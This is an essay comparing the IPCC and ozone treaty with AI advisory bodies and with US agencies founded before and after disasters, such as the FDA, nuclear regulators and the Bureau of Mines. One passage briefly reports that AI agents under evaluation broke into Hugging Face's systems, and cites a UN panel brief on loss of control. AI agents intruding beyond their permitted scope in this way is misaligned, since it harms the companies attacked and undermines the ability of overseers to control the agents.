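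The other response began with a letter from Tolba to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz. American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Department of Energy complained that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first. An assessment run by governments gave the Department of Energy official experts, the White House a delay, and the other two a route to a treaty. The WMO's executive council adopted the American idea in June 1987, and the IPCC first met in November 1988 with Bolin as chairman.

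The council made its decision a year before the North American heatwave of 1988 and the Toronto conference that June, which called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments therefore cannot have created the IPCC in response to those events, though this is a common explanation.

A lack of evidence does not explain the choice very well either. Agrawala argues that the evidence on climate change in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when states signed the Vienna Convention. The obstacle was that a serious response might mean restructuring the energy industry in every country, and no coalition of influential governments wanted to start. Agrawala had worked as an analyst for the IPCC and relied partly on interviews conducted a decade after the events, so the account of each agency's motives is less certain than the account of their compromise.

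### Relevance without prescription

The IPCC's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel can estimate how far emissions must fall to keep warming below 2°C, but it cannot tell governments to adopt that limit. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired its working group on cutting emissions, compared scientists to mapmakers, and policymakers to navigators who choose the route.

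The division between scientific advice and negotiation was less strict at first. In 1989 the UN General Assembly asked the heads of UNEP and the WMO to use the IPCC to recommend elements of a climate treaty, and one of the panel's working groups began to discuss them. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a process in which developing countries had played little part, and pressed the Assembly to take over. The Assembly created a separate negotiating committee in 1990. The IPCC lost its part in drafting the treaty because some states wanted a stronger voice in the negotiations, which is a different motive from wanting weak rules.

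Facts are also hard to separate from values. In 1995 governments refused to approve a working group report that valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. The report used these figures to calculate the damage from climate change, but the calculation already contained a judgement about whose losses matter.

Experts write the IPCC's long reports, and both experts and governments review them. Government delegates must then agree by consensus on every line of the short summary for policymakers, so one determined government can block a sentence.

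Delegates did so in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary sorted countries into four income groups and showed that emissions were growing fastest in the middle-income ones. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and one of the report's authors, later described how a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting these figures. King's *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* quotes Broome as saying that other countries "strongly opposed the deletion" but could not prevent it. The argument was still going on at 4:15 a.m. The Center for American Progress compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and also found that the figures had been removed.

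The full report kept the figures, but the deletion mattered because ministers are much more likely to read the summary than the full report. Another of the report's authors, Yacob Mulugetta, called the final summary "fairly balanced". At the same session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), Saudi Arabia and China wanted the summary to say that it recommended no particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are not meant to prescribe policy. Delegates agreed to state that the report did not recommend any particular option.

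Approval can also make a finding harder for governments to disown. In 1995 they accepted the sentence "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate change". The chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, then used it to argue for a legally binding treaty.

### How the ozone treaty binds states

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits each state's production and consumption of listed chemicals, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Because imports count, a country cannot meet its consumption limit by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad.

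The limits became much stricter within five years. For the main CFCs in developed countries, they were:

| Meeting | Limit compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Developing countries had more time, and members could agree to exempt essential uses.

Members review the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which now cover ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panels can report that the ozone layer is thinning faster than expected, or that industry could replace a chemical by a certain date. They cannot change the limits. The members can, through a procedure called adjustment:

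1. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting.
2. The members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, normally six months after official notice, without fresh ratification.

Suppose 80 developing countries and 40 others vote. If 70 developing countries and 10 of the others support a proposal, it reaches two thirds but fails because it lacks a majority of the others. If 58 developing countries and 22 of the others support it, it passes, and the 40 countries that voted against it have to comply or leave the treaty.

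The procedure for adjusting existing controls is fast. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which members agreed in London on 29 June, took effect the following March. Those agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all members from September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. States therefore agreed in advance that a majority could tighten existing controls, but each kept the right to refuse controls on new chemicals.

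The ozone panels have no more authority than the IPCC. In both cases, states kept the binding powers for their own meetings. The important difference is what those meetings can do with the advice. Under the ozone treaty, an outvoted government may have to stop making a chemical, whereas the same government could block a sentence in an IPCC summary.

### Why states accepted limits on CFCs

Cost is probably the largest part of the explanation. CFCs mattered to a few industries, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Agrawala cites this difference and the strength of the American fossil fuel lobby as main reasons the ozone negotiations could not serve as a model for climate change. Agrawala also thinks some officials resented Tolba's dominance of the ozone talks and did not want him to run the climate talks as well.

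A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. This made production easier to monitor, but on Olson's theory it should also have made the companies formidable opponents. Their interest in resisting weakened because large companies could hope to sell the replacements, and a ban would create demand for them. Agrawala notes that the major industry groups were no longer opposed by the time states negotiated the protocol. Replacements for many uses were not yet on sale in 1987, so substitutes were partly a result of the treaty as well as a cause of it.

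The protocol also discourages free riding by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. In an example with invented numbers, joining costs a country 10 and brings it 3 in benefits that it would not get otherwise, so without trade restrictions it would stay out. The restrictions would cost it 12 if every other country had joined, and proportionally less if members controlled a smaller share of world trade. Joining therefore pays when members control more than 7/12 of world trade, or about 58%. If substitutes lower the cost of joining from 10 to 4, the threshold falls to about 8%. Trade measures therefore work best when compliance is fairly cheap. A climate treaty could include them too, but nearly all traded goods take energy to produce, so the restrictions would have to cover far more goods.

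In May 1985, two months after states signed the Vienna Convention, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. States had agreed only to cooperate before the discovery and accepted binding cuts after it, which fits the claim about anticipatory bodies fairly well. But the Montreal Protocol was also partly anticipatory, though alarm about the hole probably sped it up. When states signed it, researchers had not settled the cause of the hole, and there was no disaster with identifiable victims. Its preamble refers to "likely" effects and "precautionary measures", and to controls that some countries had already adopted. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole.

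The climate negotiations suggest that alarm alone would not have been enough. The heat of 1988 raised public concern about warming, and the Toronto conference had already proposed a 20% cut in emissions, but states did not accept it. Two cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, but they are evidence against the idea that states accept binding limits only after a catastrophe, because many states accepted limits on CFCs when the cost was low and the industry had stopped opposing them.

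### The IPCC model carried over to AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC. The commission would build agreement about risks, while another organisation would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. Governments have since created two advisory bodies of this kind, but no international body with the power to set binding standards.

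The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. The British AI institute provides its secretariat. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, was the source of the phrase "evidence dilemma". Its terms limit it to summarising existing research and bar it from recommending policy.

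The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar restriction. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs. This wording was already in a draft from the UN (2025) that June, so it was not a last-minute concession. The panel must work from existing research and may not deal with military AI. No more than two of its 40 members can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand documents from a company or test a model without permission.

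The Assembly passed the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the appointment of the members in February 2026 was contested. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Inquirer quoted an American official as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Since the panel has no authority over anybody, the objection makes more sense as a worry about what its findings could lead to. If so, a government's reluctance to be bound can lead it to oppose even an advisory body.

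Unlike the IPCC, the new panel does not have its findings approved by governments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's members serve as individuals, like the scientists at Villach, although its co-chairs must report to the Assembly.

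The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been fast because it is independent. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, but the AI panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. In September the panel issued a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief concluded that stopping the agents did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable ones, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. If the United States had been able to block individual sentences, as governments can at the IPCC, the panel might not have published so quickly or so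 bluntly.

A panel independent of governments may still be tied to other interests. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not exclude people who have them.

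### Whether an adviser gains credibility by having no power

Supporters of the IPCC's design argue that its lack of power makes its findings credible. If the panel could order emissions cuts, every government would have a reason to fight over its membership and dispute its science. Because it can only report, it threatens governments less, so rival states can take part and later negotiate from the same facts. Bolin similarly kept the IPCC from directing research priorities because he thought influence over funding would politicise it.

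The IPCC's early record gives this argument some support. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, attended the IPCC's plenary sessions in 1988, and 98 attended in 1995. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the climate treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that states would "definitely not" have signed the 1992 convention without the IPCC. But Ripert had also chaired an IPCC committee, and participation could have grown simply because the panel paid for experts from developing countries to attend.

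The IPCC's lack of binding powers has not kept politics out of its work. Fossil fuel lobbyists submitted the same comments several times through different channels, and governments argued through the night over the Berlin summary. Both had reason to, because the IPCC's findings influence negotiations whether or not it has powers of its own. The American vote against the UN panel also suggests that an advisory body cannot keep rival states involved just by lacking binding powers.

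Neutral language can also hide things that policymakers need to know. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, in an apparent attempt to be neutral. The non-prescriptive rule does not require this omission, because a panel can say who made a decision without telling governments how to respond.

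The more serious objection is that findings change little without binding obligations. The 1992 climate convention committed states to avoid dangerous climate change but set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls the Kyoto agreement of 1997 "a modest first attempt" to limit emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but its reports have not been enough to stop the rise.

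The ozone panels were just as powerless, yet the treaty's members used their first assessments to turn a 50% cut into a complete phase-out. The credibility argument is therefore a good reason not to let scientists set limits, but a poor reason for states not to set any. The UN's AI panel reports to an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet next in New York in May 2027. The meeting's co-chairs will seek "common understandings" on priorities for international governance, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to make them binding.

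## Comparing agencies founded before and after disasters

Some public bodies founded before disasters have binding powers and some do not, and the same is true of those founded after disasters. For example, the ozone treaty set binding limits before any catastrophe had identifiable victims, while several bodies that governments founded after catastrophes have no binding powers.

| | Advisory or information powers only | Binding powers |
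|---|---|---|
| **Before a disaster** | Office of Technology Assessment, IPCC, first AI safety institutes | US nuclear licensing (1954), Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1974) |
| **After a disaster** | US Bureau of Mines (1910), Chemical Safety Board (1990), European Systemic Risk Board (2010) | US safety review of new drugs (1938), proof that drugs work (1962) |

Bodies that can demand information are in the left-hand column because they cannot forbid the activity, though those in the top left cell mostly just study and advise. The entries are only examples, so the number in a cell does not indicate how common that combination is. The examples can show what besides timing decided how much power lawmakers granted.

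### Drug safety after two disasters

Harvey Wiley, the government chemist often called the father of the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, expected to need little force. Junod (2018) writes in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* that Wiley believed chemists would find the bad products and explain the problem to the makers, who would then fix it. The act did let the government seize goods and prosecute offenders, but only once the goods were on sale.

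It also contained no ban on harmful drugs. Cavers points out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not stop the distribution of a lethal drug that met its own standard of potency and was not mislabelled. Worthless remedies were hard to remove too. Banbar was a horsetail extract that would kill a diabetic who took it instead of insulin, and its maker stood trial and won.

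Cavers, a law professor, helped draft a replacement for the 1906 Food and Drugs Act in 1933. The drafters kept the FDA's role like that of a police force, acting after a violation. Cavers thought that requiring licenses before sale would protect consumers much better if officials could make it work, but the fight over the bill convinced him that Congress would never have accepted such a binding power. He also doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of licensing.

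The bill spent five years in Congress. Drug makers opposed it, as did apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from sprays. Most newspapers ignored it, which Cavers attributed largely to fear of losing advertising revenue.

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's pharmacist had checked only the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance, although an animal test or a search of the published literature would have revealed the danger. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports the deaths of 71 adults and 34 children, while FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years* reports 107 deaths. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons on the market, but its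 only legal ground for doing so was that the label was false, because an elixir has to contain alcohol and this one did not.

Cavers notes that the deaths could well have occurred even if Congress had already passed the bill, because no version of it required anyone to check a drug before sale. Royal Copeland, the New York senator who sponsored the bill, introduced a separate measure on new drugs before the end of the year. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a fuller version from the House became part of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that June. The new procedure worked as follows:

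1. The maker applied to the government with safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing process, samples and a proposed label.
2. The government had 60 days to review the application and could extend this to 180.
3. It could refuse if the tests were inadequate, or if it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.
4. If it did nothing, the application took effect and the drug could go on sale.
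5. It could suspend the application later if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

The maker could appeal to a federal court. The default still favoured the maker, but the government could now refuse a drug without first proving it was dangerous.

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a "tragedy narrative" common among scholars of regulation, in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes elected officials to act. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, explains the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act this way, crediting the outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and getting the whole bill through Congress.

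Cavers, who wrote within months of the vote, supports the first half of this account much better than the second. He had seldom doubted that some law would pass, and the Senate had already approved a version of the bill in March 1937, before the poisonings. He also saw little sign that the public was roused. The *New York Times* mentioned the bill on its front page once in five years, and consumer organisations were still writing to ask about its progress five months after it became law.

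The opponents also kept winning on other points. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could only order an advertiser to stop. In June the House passed a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Apple growers had wanted the clause, and Cavers wrote that "apples outweighed arguments". Negotiators later softened it. The disaster seems to have made one clause, which dealt with the kind of failure that had just killed people, very hard to oppose, but it did not weaken industry's influence over the bill as a whole.

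FDA officials had also prepared for such a moment. The law barred them from spending public money to lobby Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of harmful but legal products, which a journalist named the "Chamber of Horrors". Carpenter's later book on the agency, reviewed in the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, documents how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

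The next large addition to the FDA's powers came in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* notes that the FDA had never approved the drug for sale in the United States. That October, Congress required drug makers to provide evidence that a drug worked. It also ended automatic approval, so a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

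The 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective did not match the harm from thalidomide very closely, since the drug worked as a sedative and its danger was to the fetus. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and doubtful medical claims since 1959, and the disaster helped pass a bill he already had. Whether this counts as regulation after a disaster also depends on whether a disaster mostly abroad counts, because the safety review required by the 1938 law had largely spared Americans.

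The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 gave new powers to an agency that already existed. If agencies are compared by their powers at founding, the relevant date is 1906, when the government's chemists received modest binding powers after journalists exposed the food industry's practices. Drug law is therefore good evidence that disasters help existing agencies gain power, but not that agencies founded after disasters start with more power than those founded before them.

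### Nuclear licensing before any reactor disaster

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if they obtained licences. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a two-step procedure. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC granted if it accepted the company's safety analysis. Once the plant was complete, the company needed another licence to load fuel and start the reactor.

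These were full binding powers over an industry that barely existed, and officials had to use them without much knowledge. Engineers did not know how well steel would last under stress in a reactor, or how radiation would affect the materials around it. The AEC therefore judged each application separately. It issued a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose undue risk, and left some safety questions to be settled during construction. Unsolved scientific problems had been one of Cavers's reasons for doubting that the government could license drugs in 1933, but comparable gaps in knowledge did not stop Congress from authorizing reactor licensing in 1954.

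The government's monopoly probably explains much of the difference. Licensing would have restricted drug makers in 1933, who were free to sell what they liked, but in 1954 it gave power companies a way to run reactors, which they had had no right to do. If the bill had failed, the ban would have remained, so they had little reason to organise against it. At hearings in 1953, private firms had complained about the secrecy that kept them out of the field. Walker and Wellock record no campaign against licensing as such, though their official history is short and might leave out a minor one.

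But if the monopoly were the whole explanation, regulators should have found it hard to impose new burdens between the start of a private industry and its first serious accident. At first they did hold back. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the new industry. The commission also gave a group of companies led by Detroit Edison a permit for an experimental type of reactor, although its own expert advisers had reservations.

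By 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was imposing costs on companies. After doubts arose about emergency cooling systems, it issued criteria that would force some plants to run at lower power. It also proposed design objectives that would cut the permissible release of radioactive material by a factor of about 100, and industry representatives protested. Congress gave the AEC authority over the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes, although by then most utilities planning plants on inland waters had accepted the need for cooling equipment. This was years before the first major accident at an American commercial reactor. Environmentalists, scientists and a federal court had pushed the AEC to be stricter, and it could tighten most of its safety requirements without a new law.

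The monopoly therefore helps explain how the AEC got its powers, but not why it began to use them more strictly. A regulator that already has broad authority can respond to a warning or a lawsuit, whereas an advisory body has to wait for a legislative majority.

In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had long complained that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The energy crisis that followed the 1973 Arab oil embargo made the split urgent, and President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably license them faster. The NRC mainly inherited powers that Congress had granted the AEC 20 years earlier, so treating it as a separate example of a strong regulator founded before a disaster would count the same decision twice.

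In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted in an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 144,000 people left the area, although very little radioactive material escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It demanded better training for operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant. The NRC regulated more strictly after the accident but remained the same kind of body.

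Neither the 1946 law that created the nuclear monopoly nor the 1954 act was a reaction to the dangers of reactors. Walker and Wellock attribute the monopoly mainly to military secrecy, and the 1954 act mostly to competition with other countries, above all the Soviet Union. A sceptic might still say that nuclear licensing was never anticipatory, since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the technology could do. The bombings did contribute indirectly to the regulator's strength, because they were the reason for the monopoly, which made licensing easy.

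### Mining disasters that led to a research bureau

The worst mine explosion in American history killed 362 men and boys at Monongah, West Virginia, on 6 December 1907. Another killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania 13 days later, and in 1909 a fire at the Cherry mine in Illinois killed 259. Harrington (1939) wrote in *Safety Work Of The Bureau Of Mines And Some Of Its Results* that such disasters created almost a "national scandal" and virtually forced the federal government to act.

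Congress responded in 1910 by founding the Bureau of Mines, which could only study and advise. The bureau had a duty to investigate mining methods, especially in relation to safety, and to publish reports and recommendations. Under section 5 of the founding act, its staff had no authority over the inspection or supervision of mines in any state (U.S. Congress, 1910). Its engineers could not even enter a mine without permission, according to *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010). This puts the bureau on step 2, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute.

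Stronger federal powers came slowly. The dates below come mainly from *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, by the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the current regulator.

| Year | Federal powers over coal mines |
|---|---|
| 1910 | Investigate, report and recommend |
| 1941 | Enter mines to inspect them |
| 1947 | Notify owners and states of breaches of federal standards, with no enforcement; the standards lapsed after a year |
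| 1952 | Order miners out of certain underground mines when danger is imminent; penalise owners who ignore the order or refuse entry |
| 1969 | Fine owners for breaches of safety standards |
| 1977 | Inspect every underground mine four times a year, through a new agency in the Department of Labor |

The last three laws all followed disasters. An explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, preceded the 1952 act, and one at Farmington, West Virginia, which killed 78 men, led to the 1969 act, according to MSHA. The 1977 act came a year after 26 people died in Letcher County, Kentucky, according to History News Network. These laws therefore fit the view that disasters help agencies gain powers, but the founding of the Bureau of Mines contradicts the view that agencies founded after disasters are strong.

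It was reasonable to start with research because the causes of mine explosions were poorly understood. Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* reports that many people had considered the Monongah mines well equipped and safe. A committee of the West Virginia legislature concluded that lawmakers could not provide a remedy until somebody understood the cause. Experts agreed that coal dust had been involved but disagreed about the conditions that made it explode. In October 1911 the bureau set off an explosion in its experimental mine, in front of an audience, to demonstrate that coal dust could explode without flammable gas.

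This reason stopped applying long before Congress acted on the bureau's findings. Inspectors gained the right to enter mines 30 years after the demonstration, and the power to order miners out 11 years after that. About half of all deaths came from falling rock and coal, a danger miners could recognize without laboratory research.

Opposition and influence explain more of the delay. Graebner finds that mine owners had the most influence of all the groups that shaped the bureau, and he calls the result "a business reform". Scientists, miners and conservationists also supported it, so it was not simply the owners' invention. But a research bureau offered owners better knowledge of explosions without bringing in federal inspectors.

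The division of power between Washington and the states was another obstacle. States already had mining laws and inspectors, and the Supreme Court of that period read the Constitution as leaving mining mostly to them. Congress faced no such limit in the western territories. In 1891, 16 years before Monongah, it required minimum ventilation in underground coal mines there and forbade owners to hire children under 12. After Monongah, it offered only advice in the states, where its jurisdiction was unclear. Timing alone does not easily explain the difference between the two laws. Jurisdiction may not fully explain it either, because the territories also had fewer mines and probably less influential owners.

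The bureau's record as an adviser was mixed. In its first year it trained more than 50,000 miners in first aid, rescue and firefighting, and in 1912 it ran more than 10,000 tests to find safer explosives. In 1916 the bureau reported a gradual fall in the death rate after 1907, which it attributed partly to stricter state laws and partly to education and safer equipment. Graebner judged that both the bureau and the campaign for uniform state laws had minimal effect.

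### Advisers founded alongside regulators

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The board only investigates and makes recommendations, but the same law required the Labor Department and the Environmental Protection Agency to write binding rules for preventing chemical accidents.

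Similarly, the European Union founded the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole, such as a property boom that many banks are financing at once. The board can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of its recommendations must either comply or explain why they have not, which puts it on step 3. In the same reform, the EU set up three authorities for banks, insurers and securities markets that can make binding decisions in limited circumstances.

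The board is also hard to classify by founding date. It was created in response to one crisis, but its work is to anticipate the next, which may begin in a part of the financial system that nobody is watching. It therefore functions as an anticipatory body and also faces the problem of not knowing what to require.

The United States responded to the same financial crisis with a stronger body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Dodd-Frank Act created this council of regulators, which can place a large nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Timing cannot explain the difference, because both bodies were founded in the same year after the same crisis. A better explanation is that European states were reluctant to let a common body bind them, since national authorities kept most of the tools, such as the power to make banks hold more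 capital.

If researchers score the government's whole response to a disaster, the Chemical Safety Board and the Systemic Risk Board no longer count against the claim, because both came with binding rules or regulators. Only the Bureau of Mines still counts against it, since the 1910 act gave no other federal agency power over the mines. Scoring this way makes the pattern look much stronger, but researchers would have to score bodies founded before disasters the same way. A technology with an advisory institute may already be subject to general laws on fraud, product safety or data protection, and it is not obvious which of these count as part of the response.

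### What larger samples can add

Political scientists have built datasets on agency design that let researchers compare more than a handful of cases. The best known for the United States is in David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), which covers more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Lewis measures insulation, meaning the features that protect an agency from the president's control, such as fixed terms for its leaders, a requirement to appoint members of both parties and a place outside the cabinet departments. He finds that Congress insulates new agencies more when the other party holds the presidency. The book does not test whether a preceding disaster affects insulation.

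Insulation is also different from authority. A research board whose members serve fixed terms would count as well insulated even if it could not issue binding orders. The FDA has little insulation because it sits inside a cabinet department, but it can keep a medicine off the market. Lewis's data could still help if someone added each agency's powers at its founding and any disaster in the years before it.

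For international bodies, *Measuring International Authority* (2017), by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, scores 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. It measures delegation, which is how much states leave to an organisation's own staff, and pooling, which is how far states give up their individual vetoes. These measures are closer to what is needed to test the claim, but the dataset does not record whether a catastrophe came before an organisation's founding. It also covers established organisations with permanent staffs, so it leaves out small expert panels, the form that many anticipatory bodies take.

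Epstein and O'Halloran's scores for 257 laws also do not record what happened before each law passed. Romano comes closest to a direct test, finding that financial laws passed after crises contain more regulation than other financial laws, but this finding covers only one industry and concerns laws rather than agencies. No large dataset yet links the timing of a disaster to the powers of the body that followed.

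### Why the famous cases mislead

Without such data, people rely on cases they remember, partly because those cases fit the expected pattern. An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose governments founded 50 agencies before disasters and 50 after, and gave binding powers to 20 in each group, so timing made no difference. Suppose also that historians write about three quarters of the binding agencies founded after disasters, because they make good stories, but only a fifth of all the others.

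| | Binding agencies in the histories | Advisory agencies in the histories | Share binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded before | 4 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 40% |
| Founded after | 15 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 71% |

A reader of these histories would see a gap of 31 percentage points where none exists. The real distortion could be smaller or larger, but it is probably in the same direction. The elixir poisonings appear in nearly every history of the FDA, but few people outside the mining industry have heard of the Bureau of Mines.

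It is also hard to decide what counts as a disaster. Carpenter and Sin note that scholars of regulation apply the idea to sudden accidents, slow epidemics and works of journalism such as Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the 1906 food and drug law. Under a definition this broad, almost any law can be traced to a crisis, which makes the claim hard to refute.

In a dangerous industry, even a strict definition can produce false matches. Graebner counts 17 coal mine disasters in 1906, each with at least five deaths. If disasters at that rate were scattered randomly through the year, a mining law passed on a random date would have about a 99% chance of following one within three months. The match means more when the event is rare, as the elixir poisonings were, or when the new power fits the failure closely.

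Any list of agencies also leaves out the disasters after which governments founded nothing. In 1906, 1,504 people died underground in American soft-coal mines, only 219 of them in explosions, and Congress created no bureau. Graebner writes that in 1907 the researcher Crystal Eastman overheard a coroner's deputy telephone a reporter about a man killed by falling slate. The deputy assumed, apparently correctly, that the reporter would not want the story. Deaths spread over a year may not become a focusing event, even if they outnumber the deaths in a single-day disaster that does. A researcher who looks only at harms that drew a political response will overestimate how reliably harm leads governments to give agencies power.

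A better study would start with hazards instead of agencies. For each hazard, researchers would decide in advance how many deaths or how much damage counts as a disaster, and how soon afterwards a law must pass to count as a response. They would then record every body a government founded, the powers it started with and any it gained later, including the cases in which nothing happened. Ideally, the people scoring those powers would not know the hazard's history, so that a famous accident could not influence their scores.

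Disasters seem to make it easier for lawmakers to impose binding rules on an industry that was previously free of them. The clearest example is the 1938 drug clause, because one of the bill's drafters thought licensing was politically out of reach before the poisonings. There is much weaker evidence that agencies founded after disasters start out strong. The Bureau of Mines was founded after hundreds of deaths but did not get even limited enforcement powers for 42 years. Timing appears to have a moderate influence, and a government's existing control over an activity, or its lack of jurisdiction, can outweigh it.

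## The UK AI Security Institute, from voluntary testing to proposed legal powers

When Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023, it could test a model only if the developer agreed. The US Bureau of Mines had a similar weakness for its first 31 years, when it could not enter a mine without the owner's permission. Within three years of the institute's founding, British ministers were asking Parliament to give them, rather than the institute, powers to inspect AI companies.

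### A research team inside government

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI in June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world focused on advanced AI safety in the public interest. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Its budget has been about £66 million a year.

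In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change narrowed its focus to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, excluding work on bias and freedom of speech, and gave it no new powers.

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers, did research, contributed to standards and cooperated with other countries. Most of this work centred on evaluating models. The three governments announced their institutes within a few months of each other, while they were discussing the same risks at the same summit, so the institutes are closer to a single case of an anticipatory body that only advises than to three independent ones.

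### Why officials kept it out of regulation

Sunak argued in October 2023 that governments knew too little about AI to legislate yet, asking how they could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The institute's founding document said it was "not a regulator" and would "not determine government regulation". Its job was to gather information, and others would later decide on rules.

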